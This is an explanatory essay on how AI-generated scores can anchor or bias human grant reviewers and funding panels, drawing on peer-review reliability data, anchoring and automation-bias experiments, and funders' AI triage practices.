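# How AI scores influence human funding panels: anchoring, automation bias and ways to keep the decision human

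## How funding panels decide and where an AI score enters

Research funders award most competitive grants through peer review. Researchers write applications, other researchers read and score them, and a panel ranks them and recommends which ones to fund. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 95% of academic medical research funding goes through peer review. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) alone spends about $50 billion a year on health research, about 80% of it through competitive grants.

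Funders have begun to use artificial intelligence in reviewing grant applications. *Funding by Algorithm* (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, 2025) reports on two years of collaboration with 13 funders. Its case studies include the Swiss National Science Foundation's software for matching applications to reviewers and a system at the ‘la Caixa’ Foundation in Spain that scores proposals before review. The report does not advocate leaving funding decisions to algorithms.

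Matching software affects who reads an application, while scoring software evaluates the application itself. An AI score is the number or grade a model gives an application, and an AI recommendation is the model's advice to pass, fail, fund or reject it. Either may come with a rationale, the model's written justification. Where people remain responsible for the decision, the effect of an AI score depends on how they use it, which in turn depends on when they see it.

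### One competition from start to finish

The European Research Council (ERC) funds basic research in all fields. Its *Guide for Peer Reviewers* (2022) describes how its 2023 competitions for early- and mid-career researchers worked. ERC staff first checked that each application was admissible and eligible. A panel chair then assigned it to at least three reviewers, who could not discuss it with one another. Each reviewer wrote comments and gave the project and the applicant separate marks from 1 (non-competitive) to 5 (exceptional), in half-point steps.

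The panel then met, with a chair and normally 11 to 17 members. A lead reviewer could introduce the application, the members discussed it, and the panel graded and ranked it. The panel did not have to follow the individual marks, and could reject a proposal that its reviewers had liked if the discussion revealed an important weakness.

The ERC evaluated proposals in two steps. In the first, panel members read a short version of each proposal and advanced the best, up to a limit of three times the panel's budget. In the second, members and outside specialists read the full version, and the panel interviewed the applicant. The ERC then merged the panels' rankings into one list and funded proposals from the top until the money ran out, at a point called the funding line. A proposal could receive a top grade and the panel's recommendation for funding but still get no grant because it fell below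 the line.

At UKRI, the United Kingdom's main public research funder, applicants usually get a chance to answer the reviewers before the panel compares applications, according to *How we make decisions*. At NIH, at least three reviewers give each application a preliminary score from 1 (best) to 9. These scores help determine which applications the panel discusses, according to *Scoring and Summary Statements*, a guide from NIH's neurology institute, NINDS. After the discussion, every member votes privately, and NIH averages the votes and multiplies by ten, so an average of 1.3 becomes a score of 13, according to *Scoring & Summary Statements* from NIAID, NIH's allergy and infectious disease institute. Members who did not review the application in depth can see the scores of those who did before they vote, so other people's scores were influencing panellists long before AI scores were available.

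The funding line is not always a strict cutoff. Some NIH institutes used to publish paylines, scores beyond which they would not normally fund. NIH (2026) no longer allows these, and institute directors also weigh factors such as career stage and geographic balance. A further 2026 proposal, summarised by FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, would let even NIH programme staff see only a broad category instead of the panel's final score. The Swiss National Science Foundation has sent good but not excellent proposals to a lottery. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) proposes a statistical rule for choosing which proposals enter the draw. The rule estimates each proposal's rank with a margin of uncertainty, then draws lots among similar proposals whose margins overlap the provisional line. Under such a rule, a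 small shift in a score can move an application into or out of the draw without determining whether it is funded.

### How far reviewers agree

Funding panels rely on scores that vary a good deal from one reviewer to the next. Hesselberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders, written between 2013 and 2024. Reviewers scored each application from 1 (poor) to 7 (excellent). After exclusions, the main analysis covered 89,284 reviews. On average, a reviewer's score differed from the mean score for the same application by 0.57 points.

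Whether 0.57 points is a lot depends on how far apart the applications themselves are. The usual measure for that is the intraclass correlation, the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications:

ICC = variance between applications ÷ (variance between applications + variance among reviews of the same application)

A reliability of 1 means that reviewers of the same application always agree, and 0 means that scores don't depend on the application at all. For a single review, reliability at the four Norwegian funders was between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging several reviews raises reliability because reviewers' individual quirks partly cancel. If one review has reliability r, the mean of k independent reviews has reliability kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). These funders averaged 3.5 to 4.7 reviews per application, which raised reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. Reaching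 0.75, which researchers commonly call "good", would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application, and few funders could afford that many.

The intraclass correlation can be low even when reviewers' scores are close. At the Foundation Dam, one of the four funders, reviewers deviated least from their group's average, yet the intraclass correlation was the lowest. Scores there were so close together that even modest disagreement outweighed the differences between applications. When scores are this close, a shift of a few tenths of a point, from whatever source, can also move an application ahead of many others.

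Consistently harsh or generous reviewers account for little of the disagreement over applications. Hesselberg and colleagues analysed the variance in disagreement, not the variance in the scores, and traced only 3.1% of it to stable differences between reviewers. Removing every reviewer's habitual strictness or leniency would have cut disagreement by about 1.5%. Another 24.1% of the variance lay between applications, some of which divide reviewers more than others. A further 55.2% was residual, mostly reflecting how a particular reviewer responded to a particular application. This residual share is hard to interpret because the data cannot separate a considered difference of opinion from a reviewer's off day.

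Reviewers also often disagree about applications near the funding threshold. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable in 81–82% of cases among the poorer applications, but in only 33–35% among the top-scoring ones. Their scores differed by more points on the poorer applications, but mostly well away from the threshold. Heyard and colleagues likewise describe reliability as especially low near the funding line.

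A shared AI score might bring reviewers' scores closer together, but agreement alone would prove little. Hesselberg and colleagues point out that scores can converge after a panel discussion through deference or groupthink, with no gain in information. If five reviewers all drift towards the AI score, the intraclass correlation, which measures their agreement, can rise even if the AI score is worthless.

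### Four places where an AI output can enter

A funder can run a model over every application and use the results for triage, the sorting of applications before full review. How much people can still change then depends on what happens to the low-scoring applications. At la Caixa, human experts quickly review the lowest-scoring proposals, and the foundation skips full review only when the model and two reviewers all judge a proposal weak, so either reviewer can keep it in the running, according to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026). In a UKRI-funded cybersecurity call, AI removed half of the applications before a human saw them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). A panel can't consider applications removed this way unless someone reopens them, as the organisation CRANE agreed to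 do for that call after a backlash, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

Some systems show the reviewer an AI assessment beside the application. *SAGE* (2026) describes one that breaks a funder's method into 8 criteria, 37 subcriteria and 228 single aspects, drafts a judgement on each with links to the evidence, and combines them into a "pre-review". The expert can inspect the evidence, strike out a claim or revise a score. But the funder has no record of what the reviewer would have written without the draft unless it collects an independent first score, entered before the reviewer sees any AI output. Some funders forbid this arrangement. Under the ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), reviewers may not have AI assess a proposal or use an AI summary to avoid reading it in full.

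A model's output can join the individual reviews before the panel meets. KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat*, an Open University announcement, describes a UKRI-funded project that set out to test a model as a third reviewer and as a "meta-reviewer" that combines the reviewers' opinions. The panel can override the model in either role, which means deciding against the AI recommendation. But the score may affect the outcome before the meeting. Suppose two people give an application 6 and 5 out of 7, and a model acting as the third reviewer gives it 2. The average drops from 5.5 to 4.3. If the funder uses averages to choose what the panel discusses, the application may never come up, and the panel won't have the chance to override the model. A summary has a different influence, because panel members usually review only some of the applications in depth and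 rely on what others have written about the rest.

An AI score can enter after people have scored the applications. UKRI plans something close to this. The measures it is introducing from October 2026 include a retrospective trial that will compare what AI would have concluded about past applications with the decisions people made. The model cannot have affected those decisions because they have already been made. A funder that made the same comparison during a live competition could keep the human scores on file and reopen only the applications where the model's and reviewers' scores were far apart. People keep the most control when the AI score comes after their own, but the choice of what to reopen matters. If staff reopen only rejected applications that the model scored highly, any changes will move decisions towards the model's assessments.

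### Anchoring, automation bias and reliance

An AI score can distort a reviewer's judgment in two ways. Anchoring occurs when a number the reviewer has already seen pulls their own estimate toward it, and it can happen even if they read every page of the proposal. Automation bias occurs when the reviewer accepts a machine's output instead of looking for and checking the evidence themselves.

In an invented example, an engineer applies for money to build a cheap sensor that finds leaks in water mains. An annex to the application reports a year of field trials, but the model misses it. The AI score is 3 out of 7, and the rationale lists a lack of field data as a weakness.

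Reviewer A reads the whole file, including the annex, and would give it a 6 on her own. After seeing the AI's score of 3, she wonders whether 6 is generous, remembers a small worry about the budget, and writes 5. This effect is called anchoring. Reviewer B, who has eleven more applications to get through that evening, shows automation bias when he reads the AI's rationale, finds it sensible, and writes 3 without opening the annex. Telling Reviewer A to read more carefully wouldn't help, because she has already read the whole file carefully.

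Her movement can be put as a number. The weight on the AI score, written w, is the share of the distance between a reviewer's own score and the AI score that the reviewer moves:

final score = own score + w × (AI score − own score)

Reviewer A moved one point out of a possible three, so her w is one third. Reviewer B has no w because he never formed a score of his own, although in the funder's records he would look like someone with a w of 1. The funder can calculate Reviewer A's w only if she wrote down her 6 first.

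Neither term implies that the advice was wrong. Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, cite earlier research that found both, including people who avoided an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Both reviewers of the leak sensor over-relied, Reviewer B completely and Reviewer A in part. If the trials in the annex had been so badly run that 3 was the right score, Reviewer B would have shown just as much automation bias but reached the right answer, while a colleague who rejected the 3 out of dislike for the software would have under-relied.

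### Why funding is a hard case

Researchers can count over-reliance only if they know which advice was wrong. In many fields this eventually becomes clear. A biopsy, for example, can show whether a radiologist was right to accept a computer's reading of a scan. This rarely happens in funding. Müller, Okasa and colleagues (2025), in *Gender and Discipline Shape Length, Content and Tone of Grant Peer Review*, repeat the psychiatrist Simon Wessely's observation that rejected proposals often represent studies that nobody will ever do. If a panel follows a bad AI score and rejects the leak sensor, the sensor may never be built, leaving no evidence of the mistake.

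*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* followed 227 funded applications to the American Institute of Biological Sciences and found that better average review scores were associated with more citations later. This is some reason to think that review scores carry information. But because all 227 were funded, the result doesn't show how rejected applications would have done.

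Following the rejected applicants instead has another problem, because winning a grant changes a career. Müller and colleagues cite a Dutch analysis in which applicants just above the funding threshold received more than twice as much funding in later years as those just below it. Applicants that close to the threshold probably differed little beforehand, so the award itself may have caused much of the winners' later success. That success is therefore poor evidence that the panel chose well.

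One response is to test whether the advice is stable rather than whether it is correct. Vardi and Sedoc ask whether a model's recommendation stays the same across repeated runs, harmless rewording and changes of context. They found that more stable recommendations tended to be ones on which independent people also agreed. This test can expose advice that changes for no reason, but not a model that is consistently wrong, such as one that misses the same annex every time. Anyone who wants to measure over-reliance in a funding panel therefore still has to choose a stand-in for the right answer. The obvious candidate is the verdict of a fuller human review, but at the Norwegian funders even the average of several reviews had a reliability of only 0.50 to 0.65.

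## How a number seen first pulls a reviewer's score

Reviewer A had some reason to consider the AI score when she lowered the leak sensor from 6 to 5, because the model had processed the application. Psychologists first demonstrated anchoring with arbitrary numbers. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They then said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw a 10 and 45 in the group that saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

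The two starting numbers were 55 points apart and the median estimates were 20 points apart, so about 36% of that gap carried over into the answers. A funder could calculate the same ratio for AI scores. If two models gave one application a 3 and a 5, the funder could show each score to a random half of the reviewers and compare the two halves' average scores. This would measure the effect on the group without asking anyone to score the application before seeing the AI's score, but it would not show how far any one reviewer had moved.

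People can also anchor on their own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups apparently multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from the result, so the group with the smaller partial product gave lower estimates.

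### Three explanations

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as a process in which people start from the number in front of them, adjust in the right direction and stop too soon. A reviewer who opens an application with an AI score of 3 beside it would ask how much better than a 3 it is, and might settle on 5 because that seems defensible. If this is how anchoring works, the timing of the AI score should matter a lot, because a reviewer who has already written down a 6 would start from that and adjust too little. The quality of the model should matter much less, since even random numbers from a wheel of fortune shifted people's estimates in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment.

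Other psychologists think anchors work through selective recall. Someone who considers whether a value could be right looks for evidence that it is, and that evidence is still on their mind when they make their own estimate. Reviewer A remembered a small worry about the budget only after she saw the 3. If this is right, an AI score should change reviewers' comments as well as their scores. A rationale that lists weaknesses should strengthen the score's pull, and arguing against the score should weaken that pull. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) tested this last idea with car experts valuing a used car. A suggested price influenced the experts less when they listed arguments against it before giving their own valuation.

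It is also possible that people move towards a number because they reasonably treat it as information. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, in *Social Influence among Experts*, set out the standard reasoning for combining two uncertain estimates. In the simplest case, neither the reviewer nor the model is systematically too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. The weight on the AI score that gives the smallest expected squared error is then

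best w = reviewer's error variance ÷ (reviewer's error variance + model's error variance)

A reviewer who is as accurate as the model should give both scores equal weight, so the best w is 0.5. If the model's error variance is four times the reviewer's and their errors are uncorrelated, the best w is 0.2. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.5, the best w falls to zero, because the AI score adds nothing useful to what the reviewer already has. This could matter for a model that learned to score from past reviews, since it may make the same mistakes as reviewers.

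If reviewers treat the AI score as information, the weight w they give it should increase with how accurate they believe the model to be. It shouldn't depend on whether the AI score is above or below their own, and a random number should have no effect. The wheel of fortune experiment, in which a random number did shift people's estimates, is therefore evidence that anchoring is not only sensible learning.

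Bornmann and Ganser (2025) found limited evidence of a similar effect in research evaluation. They asked authors to rate the quality of papers they had cited, and randomly varied the numbers shown beforehand. Citation counts had almost no effect on the ratings, even though they carry some information about a paper. The questionnaire's numerical access code, which was irrelevant to the paper, had a small but statistically significant effect. Both effects may have been small because the respondents already knew the papers.

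All three processes could operate in the same reviewer, and a change from 6 to 5 looks the same whichever one caused it. To tell them apart, a funder would have to vary something else, such as what it tells reviewers about the model's accuracy, or compare the comments reviewers write with and without the score.

### Measuring how far a reviewer moves

With an independent first score on file, a funder can rearrange the earlier formula to calculate w:

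w = (final score − first score) ÷ (AI score − first score)

Suppose a reviewer first gives an application a 6, sees an AI score of 2, and finishes at 5. Then w = (5 − 6) ÷ (2 − 6) = 0.25, which means the reviewer moved a quarter of the way to the AI score. A negative w means the reviewer moved away from it.

In experiments where people estimate a quantity, see another person's estimate and then revise, the average w is commonly around 0.3. But Soll and Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, found that relatively few people move by about 30%, because many either keep their own estimate or split the difference. Grant reviewers also often keep their own scores. In an experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues, reviewers who saw scores attributed to others changed their own 47% of the time, so w was exactly zero in more than half the cases.

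The measure works badly when the two scores are close, and if they are equal, the formula divides by zero. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) face the same problem with yes-or-no recommendations in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI recommendation when it differs from the person's own, and leave it undefined when the two agree. But an AI score that agrees with a reviewer's can still affect her, for instance by making her surer of a hasty judgment, and w doesn't measure this effect.

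Small gaps between a reviewer's first score and the AI score can also make w misleading. On a whole-number scale, a reviewer who is one point from the AI score and moves towards it has to move all the way. Suppose that, on a scale with half points, one reviewer gives a 5.5, sees a 5 and finishes at 5, perhaps because she reread the budget and would have come down anyway. Her w is 1. The reviewer who went from 6 to 5 after seeing a 2 moved twice as far, yet his w is only 0.25. The average of the two is 0.63. Dividing the total movement (1.5 points) by the total distance (4.5 points) gives 0.33, a measure that is less sensitive to half-point changes of mind. A comparison group that reconsiders its own scores without seeing an AI score also helps, since some reviewers will revise their scores regardless of what they are shown.

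Even a well-measured w doesn't show whether the reviewer was right to move toward the AI's score. Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees both recommendations and knows how likely each is to be correct. They separate the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss from following it about the right amount but in the wrong cases. Two reviewers might both have an average w of 0.3, even though one moves when the AI has correctly identified a flaw and the other moves when it has missed an annex.

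### Whether people discount a machine's number

Anchoring experiments don't settle whether it matters that the number came from a machine. Two well-known sets of experiments seem to give opposite answers.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, asked people to estimate a person's weight from a photograph, then showed them all the same estimate and let them revise their own. The average w was 0.45 among participants who believed the estimate came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those who believed it came from people. The preference for the algorithm also appeared when people forecast how songs would do in the charts, but it weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals, who made forecasts as part of their work, gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered.

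In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people predict outcomes such as how well business school applicants would later do. Some participants first watched a statistical model make predictions and saw its mistakes. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or on a human's, usually their own. In the first experiment, about two thirds of those who had not watched the model chose it, compared with about a quarter of those who had. The model was more accurate than the people, and many participants rejected it even after seeing it outperform them.

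These results conflict less than the two titles suggest. Logg and colleagues gave people no feedback on the algorithm's accuracy, and most of Dietvorst's participants who had no such feedback also preferred the model. Aversion appeared after people saw the model make errors. The tasks also differed. People who tie their pay to a model must accept all of its forecasts, while people revising an estimate can take only a little of the advice. A reviewer might strongly object to letting a model decide and still move a third of the way towards its score.

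Funding reviewers seldom find out whether a score was right, so they will rarely see a model fail as Dietvorst's participants did. But they can spot its factual mistakes. A reviewer who notices that the model's rationale overlooked a year of field trials may well distrust its scores for the other applications, including the good scores. This is a guess based on experiments about body weights and business students. Two experiments with funding reviewers, described later, give more direct evidence.

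### Panels working from their own average

A panel's own average scores might also anchor its members. In *The ABC of panel scoring* (2017), the physicist Athene Donald suggests that averaging the scores members send in and presenting the average before the discussion could influence the debate and the final scores.

Her post responds to research by the sociologist Lambros Roumbanis, who, with two colleagues, observed ten two-day panel meetings at the Swedish Research Council. He published the research in *Akademiska omdömen under osäkerhet* (2015) and later in English as *Academic judgments under uncertainty*. Panel members had read and graded their applications alone over the summer, usually three members to an application. Software then combined their grades into an average ranking, and much of the discussion focused on this ranking.

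Roumbanis argues that the ranking acted as a collective anchor. One panellist worried aloud that the group was "sticking with our initial ranking". Council staff told Roumbanis that reviewers became spellbound by the numbers, even though everybody knew how misleading they could be. Members could ask to discuss a low-ranked application, but this almost never led to a grant. In one dispute, one reviewer had graded an application 6, 6 and 6 for originality, scientific quality and competence, and another had given it 2, 3 and 2. Neither would give way, and the chair eventually entered his own grades of 4, 4 and 4. Roumbanis wonders whether the panel would have ended on fives if the chair had started with fives.

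Roumbanis's observations can't show whether a ranking survives two days of discussion because the numbers make people reluctant to change it, or because three people had read each application and mostly got it right. He had no panels that met without an average ranking, and he began to interpret the meetings as anchoring only when he reread his notes afterwards. He says he did not set out to prove or measure an effect. Some grades did move a long way. In one panel, a member reread overnight an application to which a colleague had given sixes and sevens, and came back with much lower grades. The colleague agreed to lower hers, which ended the application's chances.

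Laboratory work makes his interpretation more plausible. *The anchoring-bias in groups* reports three studies in which groups cooperating on a numerical decision were susceptible to anchors. The effect was weaker when groups had to account for how they decided, and when their members were competing. Grant panels are usually cooperative and short of time, but they have to justify their decisions.

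### Grant reviewers shown invented scores

The best evidence that other people's numbers change grant scores comes from two real funding competitions at an American medical school. For *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2021), Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues recruited 369 reviewers for 97 proposals. One competition gave awards of up to $1,000 for ideas about using computation in medicine, and the other gave up to $50,000 for research on the microbiome. Reviewers worked online and anonymously, scoring each proposal on an eight- or nine-point scale. Most then saw a range of scores, such as 2–5, which the researchers had invented but presented as coming from other reviewers. Reviewers could then change their own scores.

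Reviewers lowered their scores by 0.73 points on average after seeing lower scores, and raised them by 0.46 after seeing higher ones. Invented scores in the same range as the reviewer's own had almost no effect, and no one in the control group, who saw their own scores again, changed anything. The control group had only 38 reviews, but its results suggest that reviewers weren't revising just because they were invited to.

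Lane and colleagues conclude that seeing lower scores influences reviewers more than seeing higher ones, so sharing scores could push funders towards safe projects. This difference is less certain than the general finding that reviewers move towards the scores they see.

Reviewers who started with very high scores were mostly shown lower ones, and those who started very low were mostly shown higher ones, so the two groups differed from the outset. Proposals with middling scores could receive either. Among these, in the simplest comparison, scores fell by 0.63 when reviewers saw lower scores and rose by 0.56 when they saw higher ones. The gap widens again when the researchers compare each reviewer only with herself, with a fall of 0.91 and a rise of 0.51. An earlier paper by Teplitskiy and colleagues, apparently on the first competition alone, found the greatest contrast at the ends of the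 scale, where reviewers lowered very good scores 64% of the time but raised very bad ones only 24% of the time.

Reviewers in the microbiome competition also had to explain their decisions. One had given a proposal 5, saw a range of 1–3, and lowered her score to 3, writing that the applicants had not explained how they would control for a confounding factor. (Her w was two thirds measured against the middle of that range, and 1 measured against the top.) When the invented scores were lower than the reviewer's own, 85% of comments concerned the merits of the proposal, compared with 74% when they were higher and 62% when they were similar. This is what selective recall predicts, since reviewers who saw a low number seem to have looked for faults. But reviewers wrote the comments on the same page where they changed their scores, so some may have decided to lower their score first and found a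 reason afterwards.

It made no detectable difference whether the invented scores supposedly came from the reviewer's own field or another. A reviewer carefully weighing the scores as information might be expected to treat the two differently.

Lane and colleagues tested whether such shifts could change who gets funded by ranking the proposals before and after reviewers changed their scores. They used only the 160 reviews in which the invented range happened to include the real average of the other reviewers. Four of the top ten proposals dropped out of the top ten in one competition, and two of the top five dropped out of the top five in the other. These figures probably overstate what would happen in a full panel, because the subset had only about two reviews per proposal, so one changed score could move a proposal a long way.

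### Two trials that found no effect

*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) examined whether reviewers anchor on the score they gave first. This is one possible explanation for a frequent complaint from authors, that reviewers barely change their scores after reading a rebuttal. The researchers wrote a fake computer science paper and asked 108 doctoral students and PhDs to review it. Half saw the main result as a working animation that showed a large improvement. The other half saw the animation frozen on its first frame, where the improvement was tiny. After this second group submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, had them reload the page, and invited them to revise their scores.

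Liu and colleagues found no significant evidence of anchoring. If the reviewers had anchored on their first scores, their revised scores should have stayed below those of the comparison group, which saw the working animation from the start. The frozen-frame group's average rose from 5.52 to 5.91 on a ten-point scale, while the comparison group averaged 6.04. On the score for the paper's evaluation, which the animation affected most directly, the revised average was slightly above the comparison group's.

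The trial could easily have missed a modest effect. The frozen frame initially lowered overall scores by only about half a point, and reviewers then raised their scores by about three quarters of that. The remaining quarter could be anchoring or chance. The researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect a difference of 0.25 points, but scores varied more than they had assumed. Reviewers with little confidence in their own judgment may have stayed closer to their first scores, but the evidence is weak because each group had only 13 such people.

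A much larger trial tested whether the first person to speak sways a discussion. In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) studied 1,544 papers under review at ICML, a major machine learning conference. They asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion for about half the papers and the most critical reviewer to open it for the rest. The openers differed as intended, having given average scores of 4.03 and 2.76 out of 6. Herding would have raised the acceptance rate in the favourable group, but the conference accepted 21% of those papers and 25% of those in the critical group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reviewers' scores drew closer together by about the same amount in both groups.

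### Why the results differ

Lane and colleagues showed reviewers a number from outside, while Liu and colleagues tested whether people could revise a number of their own. A reviewer could be good at revising their own score and still be swayed by other people's. For a funder, the result from Liu and colleagues is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that asking for an independent first score won't stop reviewers from changing it when they learn something important.

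The studies also differed in what reviewers saw with the number. Reviewers in the trial by Liu and colleagues saw a corrected result and could judge how much it improved the paper. The grant reviewers received scores without reasons, so they had to decide how far to trust people they knew almost nothing about. At ICML, reviewers could read one another's reviews before the discussion began, so the opening comment was one of several opinions they already knew. Lane and colleagues, by contrast, presented a range that looked like the shared view of several reviewers.

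Liu and colleagues could test for bias because they had a comparison group, which showed how reviewers would have scored without an anchor. Lane and colleagues had no such benchmark. Their experiments show clearly that reviewers respond to other people's numbers, but not that they respond too much. A single review is so unreliable that moving somewhat towards the other reviewers' scores might have been sensible if those reviewers really had scored the proposal lower.

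An AI score resembles the invented scores more than it resembles a reviewer's own earlier score or the first comment in a discussion, because it comes from outside the panel and may include little to help the reviewer judge its accuracy. A detailed rationale would make it more like the corrected animation, if the reviewer checks the rationale against the application.

In all three sets of experiments, though, reviewers scored the work themselves before the researchers tried to influence them. When software displays an AI score at the top of an application, reviewers see it before they can score the work themselves. This is closer to the wheel of fortune experiment. If people adjust too little from whatever number they start with, the effect on grant reviewers could be larger than the half to three quarters of a point that Lane and colleagues measured.

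## Why reviewers stop checking a machine's advice

Reviewer B showed automation bias when he gave the leak sensor a 3 without opening the annex. The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues studied this failure to check in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of AI advice in hiring, quotes their definition, which covers two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they follow a machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

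Reviewer B made a commission error when he accepted the claim that the leak sensor had no field data. Suppose the budget also counts one engineer's salary twice, and the AI's rationale doesn't mention it. If Reviewer B normally checks budgets but skips this one because the rationale lists no problem there, he also makes an omission error. A colleague could catch the commission error by comparing the rationale with the application, but the omission is harder to catch because the rationale contains no false statement about the budget.

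### Experiments in simulated cockpits

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both kinds of error. Eighty undergraduates flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button when they passed points on a map, and responded when a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

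Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six, even though instruments on the same screen contradicted them.

The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 events out of 100, compared with 83.7 for those without it. The averages imply that students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. If people had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have stopped improving overall performance once it failed on about one event in five.

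The students thought the aid was fallible. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, and those who felt it let them hand over responsibility for the gauges made more. The experiment compared an automated aid with no aid at all, so it doesn't quite establish Skitka's conclusion that automation bias is unique to automated settings. A human assistant who called out most events but forgot a few might have made the students just as inattentive.

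Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system gave a false alarm of an engine fire. Before the flights, the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway.

In a 1998 simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots explaining their decisions tended to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there. A reviewer could likewise sincerely but wrongly say that he had checked the annex. The researchers also found that more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

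In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, and the pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone. The second member of each pair had to solve multiplication problems as well as watch the instruments. This makes the result more relevant to funding panels, whose members also have their own work to do and may assume that someone else has checked.

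Training had a limited effect in the same experiment. Students who learned about the two kinds of error beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among those with ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as the other students. Telling students they must verify every instruction made no reliable difference.

### Why people look less

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) traces both kinds of error to attention. People with several tasks must divide limited attention among them. If a machine handles one task well, checking it rarely turns anything up, so they check it less and concentrate on the tasks that would suffer without them. As long as the machine is right, skipping a check does no harm, so the next check seems even less worthwhile, and people may have lost the habit of checking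 by the time the machine fails.

A reviewer with a stack of applications has to decide whether to check each AI rationale against the full application. Suppose each check takes half an hour and the model makes a serious mistake in one application out of twenty. The reviewer would then spend an average of ten hours checking for each mistake found. Skipping the checks may be a sensible use of the reviewer's time, but some applicants will be judged on mistakes that a check would have revealed.

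People can also look at the evidence and fail to take it in. Parasuraman and Manzey discuss experiments in which some operators called up all the readings needed to tell that an automated diagnosis was wrong, but followed it anyway. If reviewers do the same, a log showing that someone opened the annex would not prove that they had considered its contents.

Some of the best evidence for this account comes from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), who had people do two flight tasks by hand while a computer monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. People whose computer was equally reliable throughout caught far fewer of its failures than people whose computer alternated between more and less reliable periods. When monitoring the engines was the only task, people caught the failures with little trouble. The computer's constant reliability and the competing tasks together seem to have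 drawn people's attention away from it.

### Workload, past reliability and accountability

Harder work does not always make automation bias worse. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 medical students near the end of their degrees prescribed drugs for simulated patients, using software that sometimes gave wrong advice. They acted on false alerts 66% of the time in simple cases and 52% of the time in complex ones. Interrupting them during simple cases didn't raise the rate. Compared with having no software, wrong advice increased the prescribing errors they missed by 25 to 33%, with the largest increase in simple, uninterrupted cases. Perhaps people see less reason to check the advice when a case is easy.

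Whether reviewers check a machine's advice may depend more on the effort of checking it than on the difficulty of the task. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on AI in medical education, cites research in which people deferred more to an AI output when it was harder to verify. Reviewers may therefore be more likely to accept an AI's claim that an application contains no field data than a claim that it does, because they would have to read the whole application to confirm the first but could confirm the second by finding one page.

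A long run of good advice can make people stop checking it, while a few early mistakes can make them reject good advice later. Most experiments can't show how this develops. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 accounted for how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. They propose comparing people who have had an algorithm's help all along with people who are seeing it for the first time, on the same decision. A funder could use this comparison to test whether reviewers check the twentieth AI rationale as carefully as the first.

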